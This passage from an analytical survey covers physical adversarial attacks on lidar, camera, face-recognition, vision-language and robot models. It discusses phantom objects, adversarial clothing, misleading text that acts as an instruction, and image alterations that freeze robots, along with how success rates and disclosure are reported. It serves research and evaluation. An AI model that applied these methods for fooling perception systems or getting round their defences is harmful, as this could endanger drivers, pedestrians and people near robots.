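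Other attacks target the car's estimate of its own position, which some systems calculate by matching the point cloud to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports real-world tests on ground vehicles that produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres with three different matching methods. A car usually has less than a metre between itself and the lane markings, so an error that large could make it leave its lane even if the detector recognised every object correctly.

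### Why better lidar detectors accept more phantoms

A newer study tested more detectors, but only in simulation. In *ATLAS: A Large-Scale Evaluation Benchmark for Adversarial LiDAR Perception* (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name), Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of 195 real drives. They created phantom vehicles by adding points from recorded vehicles where there was no vehicle, or removed most of the points around a real one, at rates taken from Sato and colleagues' measurements. They then ran nine detectors on the altered recordings. Here are the results for four of them, with the densest parked phantom and the widest area of removal.

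| Detector | Accuracy score, unaltered data | Accuracy score, with phantoms | Phantoms accepted | Targeted real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, one scan | 65.7 | 65.2 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, one scan and a camera | 68.6 | 67.9 | 37% | 68% |
| MSF, eight scans | 74.4 | 74.1 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT, 32 scans | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The more accurate detectors were generally better at finding a vehicle with missing points, but they also accepted more phantoms as real. One phantom in the road hardly changes the usual accuracy score, which is out of 100, because the score averages over all the objects in the recordings. The combination of lidar and camera also did poorly, even though its camera pictures were unaltered.

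Part of the advantage in finding real vehicles may come from better accuracy in general. The study counts every targeted vehicle that a detector misses, including those it would have missed without the attack, so a more accurate detector gets a lower figure even when the attack has no effect.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training technique causes the phantoms. To give a detector more examples, developers copy the points of a car from one scene and paste them into another, sometimes where another object would block the view of the car. A detector trained this way may learn that cars can appear in impossible places. The team's evidence is indirect. When they added a memory of the surroundings to one detector, it resisted removal slightly better but detected more phantoms in five of six tests. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test the explanation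 directly.

The detectors that combine several scans relied mostly on the latest one. In one removal test, a detector that uses four scans missed about 47% of the targets after a single attacked scan and about 90% after four. At the next clean scan, the miss rate fell to about 15%, even though the other three scans still came from the attack. In production cars that store road signs, by contrast, a single clear view of a sign can protect against a later hiding attack. But a detector can't assume that a vehicle, like a sign, will stay where it is.

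### Clothes and faces

Cameras that detect people use the same kind of detector as those that detect signs, but a pattern on clothing has to work while the cloth folds and the wearer turns. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested printed outfits, one outfit hid its wearer from an undefended detector in 96% of frames.

That is a model-level result. Suppose a security camera raises an alarm the first time it detects anyone. If the frames were independent, the wearer would have a 44% chance (0.96^20) of getting through 20 of them undetected, but only a 1.7% chance of getting through 100. The real chances are higher because successive frames are very similar, and higher still if the system waits for several detections in a row to avoid false alarms. The researchers did not test a whole alarm system, so we can't tell from their figure whether someone in these clothes could walk past one.

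Failing to detect a pedestrian matters more than failing to detect an intruder, but a car may also have a lidar. Printed clothing hardly changes a person's shape, so a lidar would probably still record someone whom the camera missed, and the attacker would need a second attack against the lidar.

Face recognition software usually uses a network that turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers and is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The software accepts a match if the distance between two lists is below a threshold. A phone compares the face in front of it with one stored face, while a system that searches for wanted people compares each face it sees with every face in a database.

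Suppose the threshold is 0.6, Anna's list exactly matches her stored one, and Ben's list is 1.4 away. Anna can avoid recognition by changing her appearance enough to move her list by 0.6 in any direction, but to pass as Ben she has to move it by more than 0.8 in roughly the right direction. Avoiding recognition is therefore an untargeted attack, while impersonation is a targeted one and normally harder.

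A large database makes accidental matches more likely. If one comparison in 100,000 wrongly gives a match, a stranger compared with 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of matching at least one. A researcher who claims that an accessory made the system name the wrong person therefore has to show how often the system does so without the accessory.

Researchers often use glasses frames for these attacks because the frames always sit in the same place on the face, cover an area near the eyes and rarely look suspicious. A suitable control is a pair of ordinary glasses of the same size and shape, because glasses alone can make a face harder to recognise.

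MITRE's printed pattern fooled a commercial identification service, but such a service is usually only one part of a product. A bank may also check that the face belongs to a live person, compare it with an identity document or ask an employee to look at it. Those checks can fail too, as the document check did in the wig fraud against ID.me.

### Text that a model reads correctly

Some newer driving and robot systems use a vision-language model, which takes in a picture along with a written question or instruction and answers in words. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the robot model PaLM-E, which converts pictures and sensor readings into the same kind of sequence as words so that a single language model can process them all. Because the same network handles both the owner's text instruction and a picture that includes a notice on a wall, the model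 may treat the notice as an instruction.

Suppose someone tells a robot to take a parcel to room 12, and on the way it passes a notice saying "Deliveries to reception". If the robot goes to reception instead, it has read the notice correctly, but whether it did the right thing depends on who put up the notice and whom it is for. McAfee's tape made a camera misread a number, whereas any mistake here is in how the robot acts on the notice.

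Using text changes nearly every step of the method described so far. The attacker doesn't need gradients or a surrogate. Nor does the text need special protection against blur or awkward angles, because people design lettering to remain readable in those conditions. A filter that removes faint patterns leaves the words intact. Improving the model's reading may make it more vulnerable, since it can then read smaller or more distant notices. Passers-by can read the words too, which makes the attack less concealed, but they may see nothing odd about an ordinary-looking notice.

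Text can mislead a model even without an attacker. Cars with sign recognition already pick up speed limits from trailers and billboards. A model that can read sentences could make the same mistake with an advertisement that tells customers to turn left, a warning label on a box or a notice that someone forgot to take down. A robot needs to work out which words apply to it. It can't ignore all text, because it should obey a sign that says "Wet paint" or "Road closed".

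Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by asking the model to copy out the text before they record what it does. If it copies the words correctly and still acts wrongly, the error was not in the reading. The controls should include the same scene with no sign, a sign of the same size with unrelated words, and the original words in a place where they clearly don't apply. If the robot changes course in front of every sign, the wording has little effect on its behavior.

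*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists false lidar points and misleading text and instructions placed in the surroundings as ways to corrupt a robot's picture of the world. Grouping them by effect is sensible, since all of them can lead to a bad plan, though the defences are quite different. Better measurement may expose a false lidar point, but it would only confirm that a misleading notice is there.

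### Twelve methods on thirteen models

The broadest recent comparison of attacks on such models is RedPhys, a testing platform that Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) describe in *REDPHYS*. Its 832 cases, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer, cover seven domains: driving, handling objects with a robot, grasping, physics, help for a person wearing a camera, diagnostics and general questions about a scene. The team ran 12 methods, including a simple baseline that blends two pictures, on 13 models and tested three defences on nine of those models.

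The attacker in these tests has no access to the inner workings of the target model. The team made each altered case once, using other models where necessary, and tried it on the target without adjusting it. A language model first chose a plausible wrong answer for each scene, so that the team could try to cause the same mistake with different targeted methods.

The published success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the models would have given anyway. Without an attack, they were wrong 32.9% of the time on average, so the last column below subtracts that figure.

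| What the attacker changed | Wrong answers | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The written question, by adding an instruction | 64.8% | 31.9 |
| The whole picture, faintly, using computed captions as a guide | 54.6% | 21.7 |
| The whole picture, faintly, in one step with a trained generator | 49.9% | 17.0 |
| Nothing in the picture, but a second picture with misleading text added | 49.4% | 16.5 |
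| The whole picture, by visibly blending in a second one | 44.8% | 11.9 |
| Part of the picture, faintly | 33.0% | 0.1 |

These tests all used digital images, and none involved a printed object or a robot. Neither of the two text methods placed words in the scene. One changed the question, which a person at the roadside can't do, and the other supplied a separate image. Lou and colleagues show that the models often follow misleading text, but they don't show that the models would follow a notice on a wall.

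The method that changed only part of the picture is meant to represent something like a printed patch. It had almost no effect, but it could alter only certain areas, and it could change each colour value in them by at most about 6% of the full range. A real sticker can change colours much more, for example by putting black on white, so the result is poor evidence that printed patches are harmless.

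In a smaller check on one model and 400 cases, the team rotated, resized, and brightened or darkened the altered pictures, then measured how much more often than usual the model chose the attacker's intended answer. For the picture with text, this excess barely changed, from 21.6 to 21.4 percentage points. For one of the faint computed patterns it fell from 19.1 to 13.6, but for the one guided by captions it rose from 15.9 to 19.9. The check did not measure how much of the effect is lost when the pictures are printed and photographed.

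The three defences clean the input before the model receives it. One looks for suspicious patches, another filters out patterns typical of computed changes, and the third cleans the picture, rewrites the question and adds a protective instruction. On average, the third cut wrong answers caused by the altered question from 65.6% to 43.9%, but wrong answers caused by the picture with text rose slightly, from 49.1% to 50.8%. The filter reduced the success rate of one faint pattern from 48.1% to 42.4%. It made almost no difference to either text method, because it guards against misread pixels and the model had read the text correctly.

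Larger models answered more questions correctly but were hardly better at resisting instructions. Within one family, accuracy rose from 68.9% in the smallest model to 72.8% in the largest, but both answered wrongly about 64% of the time when the question was altered. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in the smallest model made this attack more successful, with wrong answers rising from 54.6% to 66.8% in a sample of 400 cases. The main tests had reasoning switched off, and several of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, so the results don't show how well a developer's strongest model would resist.

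The team also gave some models tools, such as the ability to zoom in on part of a picture. One set of tools lowered the success rate of visual attacks by up to 5.7 percentage points on some models and raised it by up to 5.0 on others. A tool that works from the same altered picture isn't an independent check. Zooming in, for example, can reveal a detail that corrects the mistake, but it can also enlarge the attacker's pattern.

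A wrong answer isn't necessarily dangerous. For the driving and object-handling cases, annotators judged whether acting on the attacker's intended wrong answer would be unsafe. They judged 73.8% of the driving answers and 36.7% of the object-handling answers unsafe, along with 5.7% of the correct answers across the two domains. No machine acted on any of these answers, so these are judgments about possible harm.

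### Robots that stop moving

A vision-language-action model receives a camera picture and an instruction such as "pick up the carrot", and outputs movements for a robot instead of a text answer. The robot carries out one or more of these movements, takes another picture and repeats the process. Many of these models produce movements the way a language model produces text, as a series of units called tokens. One token may end the series or make the robot do nothing.

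In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that the model would choose this token whatever the instruction. They assumed an attacker who knows the model completely but not what its user will ask. An alteration computed for one instruction often fails with another, so they used many instructions at once. In each round, they replaced words with synonyms to find the wordings least likely to freeze the model, then adjusted the picture to work with those wordings too.

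The table shows how often the altered pictures froze three models, averaged over four collections of robot tasks. The alterations could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

| Model | Random noise | One instruction | Many generated instructions | Many instructions with resistant wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
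| π0 | 0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

Random noise had little effect, so the design of the alteration mattered. Most of the improvement came from using many instructions. The search for resistant wordings, the most elaborate part of the method, added 2 to 11 percentage points. The approach resembles expectation over transformation, but it varies the wording of the instructions instead of the view.

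The team argues that freezing a robot is easier to sustain than misdirecting it. If an attack makes the arm move wrongly, a camera on the arm moves with it, and the altered picture may stop working. A frozen robot keeps the same view. It may also look as if it has finished its task or is on standby, so people might not notice at once. Standing still can be dangerous if the robot is assisting in surgery, though it can be harmless if it is sorting parcels.

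But FreezeVLA tested models on benchmark images, with no physical robot or printed patch. The method makes faint changes to the entire picture, which nobody could do with a sticker on a table. An attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the model. Someone with that much access could probably stop the robot more simply, for example by sending a blank picture, though that would be easier for a monitoring program to notice.

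Some robots also have a model that predicts what a movement will lead to, which developers can use to reject dangerous movements before they happen. Liu and colleagues warn that a corrupted prediction can make a dangerous movement look safe. For instance, if an attack has already removed a person from the camera picture, the prediction may show an empty path because it relies on the same picture.

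A physical test of a patch would have to allow for the robot's movements, because its arm may block the camera's view of the patch or cast a shadow over it. Robots also fail many tasks without any interference, so researchers would need to compare the patch with a random pattern of the same size, and count completed tasks as well as wrong outputs. If a robot failed 6 of 20 attempts with the random pattern and 10 of 20 with the patch, the difference could easily be due to chance.

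## How results are counted, disclosed and reported

The percentages published in two studies of attacks on cars mean different things because the studies defined success differently. If a car passes an altered speed limit sign and shows nothing on its dashboard, the attack has failed under the rules the Harman team used in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, but it has succeeded under the rules Wang and colleagues used when they tested four production cars.

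### What counts as a success

The Harman team counted an attack as a success only if it produced the intended speed or a freeze. If the car ignored the altered sign, they counted the attack as a failure because, they said, that was a valid way for the car to respond. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a success whenever the car failed to display the correct sign in time for the driver.

Each rule makes sense for a particular attacker. A car that ignores a false sign on an empty post has done the right thing, but a car that ignores a real sign someone has altered leaves the driver without information the road authority meant to give. Harman's full-size prints would suit either purpose, since an attacker could fix one to an empty post or over a real sign.

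A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A car passes 20 altered signs. It reads 7 correctly, displays the attacker's chosen speed for 6, shows nothing for 5 and freezes at the other 2.

| Scoring rule | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen speed counts | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| The chosen speed or a freeze counts (Harman) | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Anything but the correct sign counts (Wang and colleagues) | 13 of 20 | 65% |

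The broadest rule is fair only if the car reads clean signs reliably. In the Zagreb test, cars failed to recognise 22% of untouched signs, and this rule would have counted all those failures as successful attacks. Wang and colleagues' score doesn't have this problem because the cars they tested recognised the clean signs in every run. Harman also put clean signs on its track, but the text of the paper gives no separate result for them.

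Counting a freeze as a success is reasonable if clean signs never cause one. At 50 km/h, a car whose sign recognition stops for a minute covers more than 800 metres without reading any signs. But a freeze is a different harm from a false speed limit, so a study should report the two separately. Harman's list of reactions includes no wrong speed except the intended one. If the car never displayed any other wrong speed, that is better evidence for a targeted attack than the 40% is.

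A success rate can also leave out a difficult step of the attack. McAfee wrote that if the camera misreads the sign, "the autopilot engages 100% of the time". That figure covers only the passes on which the camera misread the sign. The camera misread the taped sign in 58% of the tests, so the chance that the car sped up on a given pass was about 58%, and only if the driver had switched on the cruise control in the required way.

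### A share of what?

Harman's 40% is the share of printed signs that worked. The team chose which signs to print from the roughly 100 of its 1,500 designs that scored above a threshold when shown on a television, but the text doesn't give the number printed. If the team printed 20 signs and 8 worked, for example, those 8 would be 40% of the printed signs, 8% of the designs that passed the threshold and about 0.5% of all the designs. The two lower figures are minimums, because some of the unprinted designs might also have worked.

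The 40% figure is close to what an attacker needs to know, because computing and screening patterns take little effort compared with printing signs and driving past them. But it doesn't measure how often a computed pattern fools a car. To measure that, the team would have had to print a random sample of the 1,500 patterns, including ones that had done badly on the television.

The results of Wang and colleagues also give several percentages, depending on the question.

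| Question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many combinations of car, sign and alteration worked? | 2 of 30 | 6.7% |
| How many of those that used stop signs worked? | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| How many of the altered stop signs worked on the one vulnerable car? | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| How many cars had at least one alteration that worked on them? | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The paper leads with 6.67%, a suitable figure for judging how well published attacks transfer. An attacker who can print six signs and try them all in private would care more about the last row. None of these shares is precise, because one more vulnerable car would have doubled the 25%.

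Distance can change a result just as much. Wang and colleagues filmed the sign altered by the FTE attack from up to 30 metres away and ran the video through the detector the attack was designed to fool. The detector missed the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres, in 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, and in 74.5% between 25 and 30 metres. The average was 47.5%. A team that filmed only within 5 metres could have accurately reported a rate of nearly 90%.

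### What three runs can show

Wang and colleagues describe the attacks that worked on one car as "highly reliable (100%)". Each of those attacks succeeded in all three of its runs, but an attack with a much lower success rate could also succeed three times in a row.

An exact 95% interval contains every success rate that fits the result reasonably well. To find its lower end for three successes in three runs, look for the rate at which such a result would have a probability of only 2.5%:

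rate³ = 0.025, so rate = 0.29

The upper end is 100%, since an attack that always works would succeed all three times. The interval runs from 29% to 100%. For three failures, the same calculation gives 0% to 71%.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 100% | 2.5–100% |
| 3 successes in 3 runs | 100% | 29–100% |
| No success in 3 runs | 0% | 0–71% |
| 30 successes in 30 runs | 100% | 88–100% |
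| No success in 30 runs | 0% | 0–12% |

According to Wang and colleagues, nobody can calculate the statistical significance of a single combination, because all three runs agreed and the variance is zero. This is a limitation of the usual formula:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of runs)

If the success rate is 1, the square root is zero and the formula gives 100% ± 0, even after only three runs. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and it fails when every run has the same result. The exact method uses the probability of the result directly, so it doesn't need an estimate of the variance. It assumes only that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success.

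The team also argues that when every result equals the hypothesised value, "the data inherently confirms the hypothesis". But three failures in a row don't confirm that an attack never works, since an attack that works half the time will produce them one time in eight.

Wang and colleagues' tests were still more thorough than earlier ones. Two previous studies had tried an attack on a production car, and their researchers confirmed to Wang's team that they had run each test only once. A single success is compatible with any success rate from 2.5% upwards.

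The team reports that the 6.67% success rate across all 30 combinations is statistically significant, with p below 0.02. The discussion doesn't name the comparison rate, but zero would fit, since a t-test of 6 successes in 90 runs against a rate of zero gives a p of about 0.01. If each combination is counted once, because its three runs always agreed, p is about 0.16. The test isn't really needed, because one genuine success already proves that the rate is above zero. The confidence interval is more informative, and for two successes in 30 combinations it runs from 0.8% to 22%. That calculation treats the combinations as a random sample, although the team used the cars it could borrow or rent.

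### Why 59 runs may be worth only a few

A researcher who wants to show that an attack rarely works needs many failures. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no success in n runs would be 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. This falls below 5% at 59 runs:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If 59 runs produce no successes, the success rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 runs without a success. The intervals in the table are stricter because they leave 2.5% at each end, so they would require 72 runs for the 5% limit.

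Such numbers are hard to reach with real cars. Wang and colleagues had to drive past the sign, circle back and change the patterns by hand. Three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours for one car, or about three minutes a run. At that pace, 59 runs with one sign would take nearly three hours, the team's entire testing window of 1 pm to 4 pm. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. They considered an indoor site with controlled lighting, but knew of no earlier study in the field that had used one, and it might not represent outdoor conditions. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in robot tests, where each real attempt takes time and equipment, and often a person to supervise it or reset the scene.

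The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which repeated runs with one print on one afternoon are not. Suppose a printer's colours vary so much that half of all prints of a pattern always fool a certain car and the other half never do. The pattern's true success rate is then 50%. A team that makes only one print has an even chance of getting one that never works. If it does, it will see 59 failures in 59 runs and report with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%.

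Runs on the same afternoon also share the position of the sun, the angle of the sign, the dirt on the windscreen and the car's software. Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The equivalent number of independent runs is roughly

total runs / (1 + (runs per session − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, 59 runs in one session are equivalent to about 9 independent runs, and if ρ is 0.5, to about 2. If the team instead makes ten prints and tests each one six times, with a different day for each print, the 60 runs are equivalent to 40 independent runs at a ρ of 0.1 and about 17 at a ρ of 0.5.

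Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed their results, because the car has several chances to detect a sign on each approach and the outcome still never varied. That is probably right for the same print, car and afternoon, so more runs under those conditions would reveal little. After trying many combinations briefly, as they did, it would be more useful to retest the two that worked and a few that failed, using new prints on several days.

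### What a reader needs in order to check

A reader can't redo these calculations unless the report contains the numbers. The table shows what three studies disclosed. McAfee's entries are based on its post and the test matrix it published separately.

| Information | McAfee | Harman | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Closed camera, no particular attacker described | Closed system, only its final output visible | Closed system, attacks designed on public models |
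| Hardware and software | 2016 Model S and X, EyeQ3 chip, first version of the cruise control | Unnamed car | Four of five named models, with model years |
| Results for clean signs | Given for the webcam classifier | Clean signs on the track, no score in the text | 3 of 3 for each car and sign |
| Conditions | In the test matrix | 30–70 km/h, several hours of daylight | 5 mph, sunny afternoons, 25,000–30,000 lux |
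| Failures and individual runs | In the test matrix | Summary chart | Successes out of three for every combination |

The software version matters because a manufacturer can change a car's behaviour after selling it. McAfee found that its car seemed to accelerate only with the first version of the cruise control. Someone who tested the same model with newer software might see no acceleration and wrongly conclude that McAfee had made a mistake.

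A percentage is hard to interpret without the counts behind it. If Harman's 40% means 4 signs out of 10, the exact 95% confidence interval is 12% to 74%, but if it means 16 out of 40, the interval is 25% to 57%. McAfee's test matrix shows the benefit of publishing every run. McAfee's post says only that the stickers worked "with a high rate of reproducibility" and gives no rate for the tape. Readers know that the tape failed in 18 of 43 tests only because The Register reported the counts from the matrix.

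Even a detailed paper may not be enough for another team to rebuild an attack. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three attacks without public code, and the table compares their versions with the published ones. The first two columns of figures use each paper's own detector and distances. The last two show how often the attacks fooled models they were not designed on.

| Attack | Published | Rebuilt | Published, on other models | Rebuilt, on six other models |
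|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 35.7% |

The rebuilt SIB scored 24 percentage points higher in its original set-up, so it may be a stronger attack than the one in the paper. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to details such as the settings used to compute the patterns and the photographs used to make them robust. They say an exact copy was impossible without the code.

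The results differ much more on target models that the original papers didn't use. On these, the rebuilt RP2 did more than twice as well as published, and the rebuilt FTE less than half as well. Because the models are different, these figures don't contradict the published ones. Wang and colleagues call the results very similar on average (39.1% compared with 51.6%), but the two large differences partly offset each other in that average.

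Wang and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of the FTE attack on four cars, and it failed on all of them. The attack may not work on most cars, or the rebuilt version may transfer less well than the original. Another team could find out which if it had the original code. Wang and colleagues say they will publish their own code and data.

### Telling the manufacturers

Code that helps other researchers check an attack also helps anyone who wants to carry it out, so security researchers usually tell the manufacturer before they publish. McAfee informed Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published on 19 February 2020. This gave them 145 and 139 days, longer than the 90-day wait described in McAfee's post.

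According to McAfee, Tesla and Mobileye were interested and grateful, but neither planned to fix the problem in existing cars. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera could handle such signs. Publicly, though, it dismissed the findings. In CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, it said that driver assistance systems concentrate on harder problems because regulators determine the fonts on road signs. Standard fonts make digits easier to tell apart, but they help little once tape has changed a digit's shape. Tesla did not immediately reply to CBS News or Gizmodo.

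Waiting protects people only if the manufacturer uses the time to fix the problem. Without a fix, the old cameras were as easy to fool in February as they had been in September. Owners could at least learn from the publication that they should check the speed their car had picked, though pranksters could also learn what to do. McAfee could hardly have described the error without revealing the method, which was a strip of tape. The attack affected only old hardware, and a driver could stop the acceleration by braking, so publishing was probably the right decision.

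Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars and reported the two successful attacks to the company concerned. They did not say which four of the five listed models they had tested, partly because of their agreement with the companies. They described this as the least anonymity that would still protect the companies.

The agreement makes it harder for a thief or vandal to pick a target, but it also means that people who own one of the five models can't tell whether theirs missed the altered stop signs. Another laboratory that wanted to repeat the result might have to rent all five, and nobody outside the company can check whether a later software update has fixed the problem.

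An attacker needs to know both the pattern and the car it fools, so researchers can reduce the danger by withholding either. McAfee published both, while Wang and colleagues showed pictures of the patterns but did not name the cars. Naming the car and withholding the pattern would be more useful to owners, but it would tell a skilled attacker which car to target, and the methods for computing patterns are public. Researchers could also share the cars' names and the print files in confidence with a few other laboratories, so that the test can be repeated independently. An agreement to keep the names secret could expire on a set date, such as six months after the manufacturer releases a fix. Permanent secrecy is hard to justify for a safety function, because buyers will continue to rely on that function.

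Researchers face fewer conflicts of interest over safety during the test itself. Wang and colleagues made sure that no other cars or people were on their rooftop and that nobody could see the patterns from a public road.

### From "highly academic" to "hijacked"

McAfee ended its post with what it called a reality check, saying that an attacker could feasibly use such a method to cause harm but that the work was "highly academic at this time". Claims Journal (2020) reported that the company also said the issue was not a serious risk to motorists.

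The headlines were less restrained. TechRadar warned that attackers could hijack smart cars, and MIT Technology Review wrote that hackers could make a Tesla accelerate by 50 mph. The trade magazine FenderBender began by saying that tape had fooled a "Tesla self-driving program", although the function was a cruise control that took its speed from a sign. The Next Web's *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape* (2020) was more careful, limiting its claim to "some" Teslas and mentioning that the driver had braked, but its first sentence described the researchers as hackers.

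McAfee was partly to blame for coverage that overstated the result. It wrote in its summary of the "ultimate finding" that the tape caused the car "to autonomously speed up to 85 mph", then explained in the next sentence that the driver braked well before the car reached that speed. The Register repeated the stronger claim in its opening sentence. Journalists in a hurry will usually quote the sentence labelled as the finding, so that sentence should include the result's limits.

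Some outlets did explain the limits. Gizmodo reported that the Teslas were old models, that the company had since stopped using Mobileye's cameras, and that a newer camera had not made the error in very limited tests. The Drive wrote of the viral video that there was "a bit more to the story".

CBS News quoted Jason Levine, director of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, as saying that the study demonstrated how dangerous the feature could be for everyone on the road. He also called the name "AutoPilot" misleading. McAfee tested how a camera read a sign, and its study contains no evidence about accidents or drivers' trust, though drivers may well trust the system too much because of its name.

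The same article exaggerated earlier research. It credited Dawn Song, the Berkeley professor, with stickers that made a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph limit. This almost certainly refers to her work with Eykholt and colleagues. They tested their stickers on classifiers they had trained themselves, not on a self-driving car. CBS News also wrote that hackers had put stickers on a road to trick a Tesla into the wrong lane "in traffic". According to the Harman paper, which cites a 2019 study of Tesla's lane detection by the Chinese company Tencent, nobody had yet demonstrated the sticker attack in real driving conditions.
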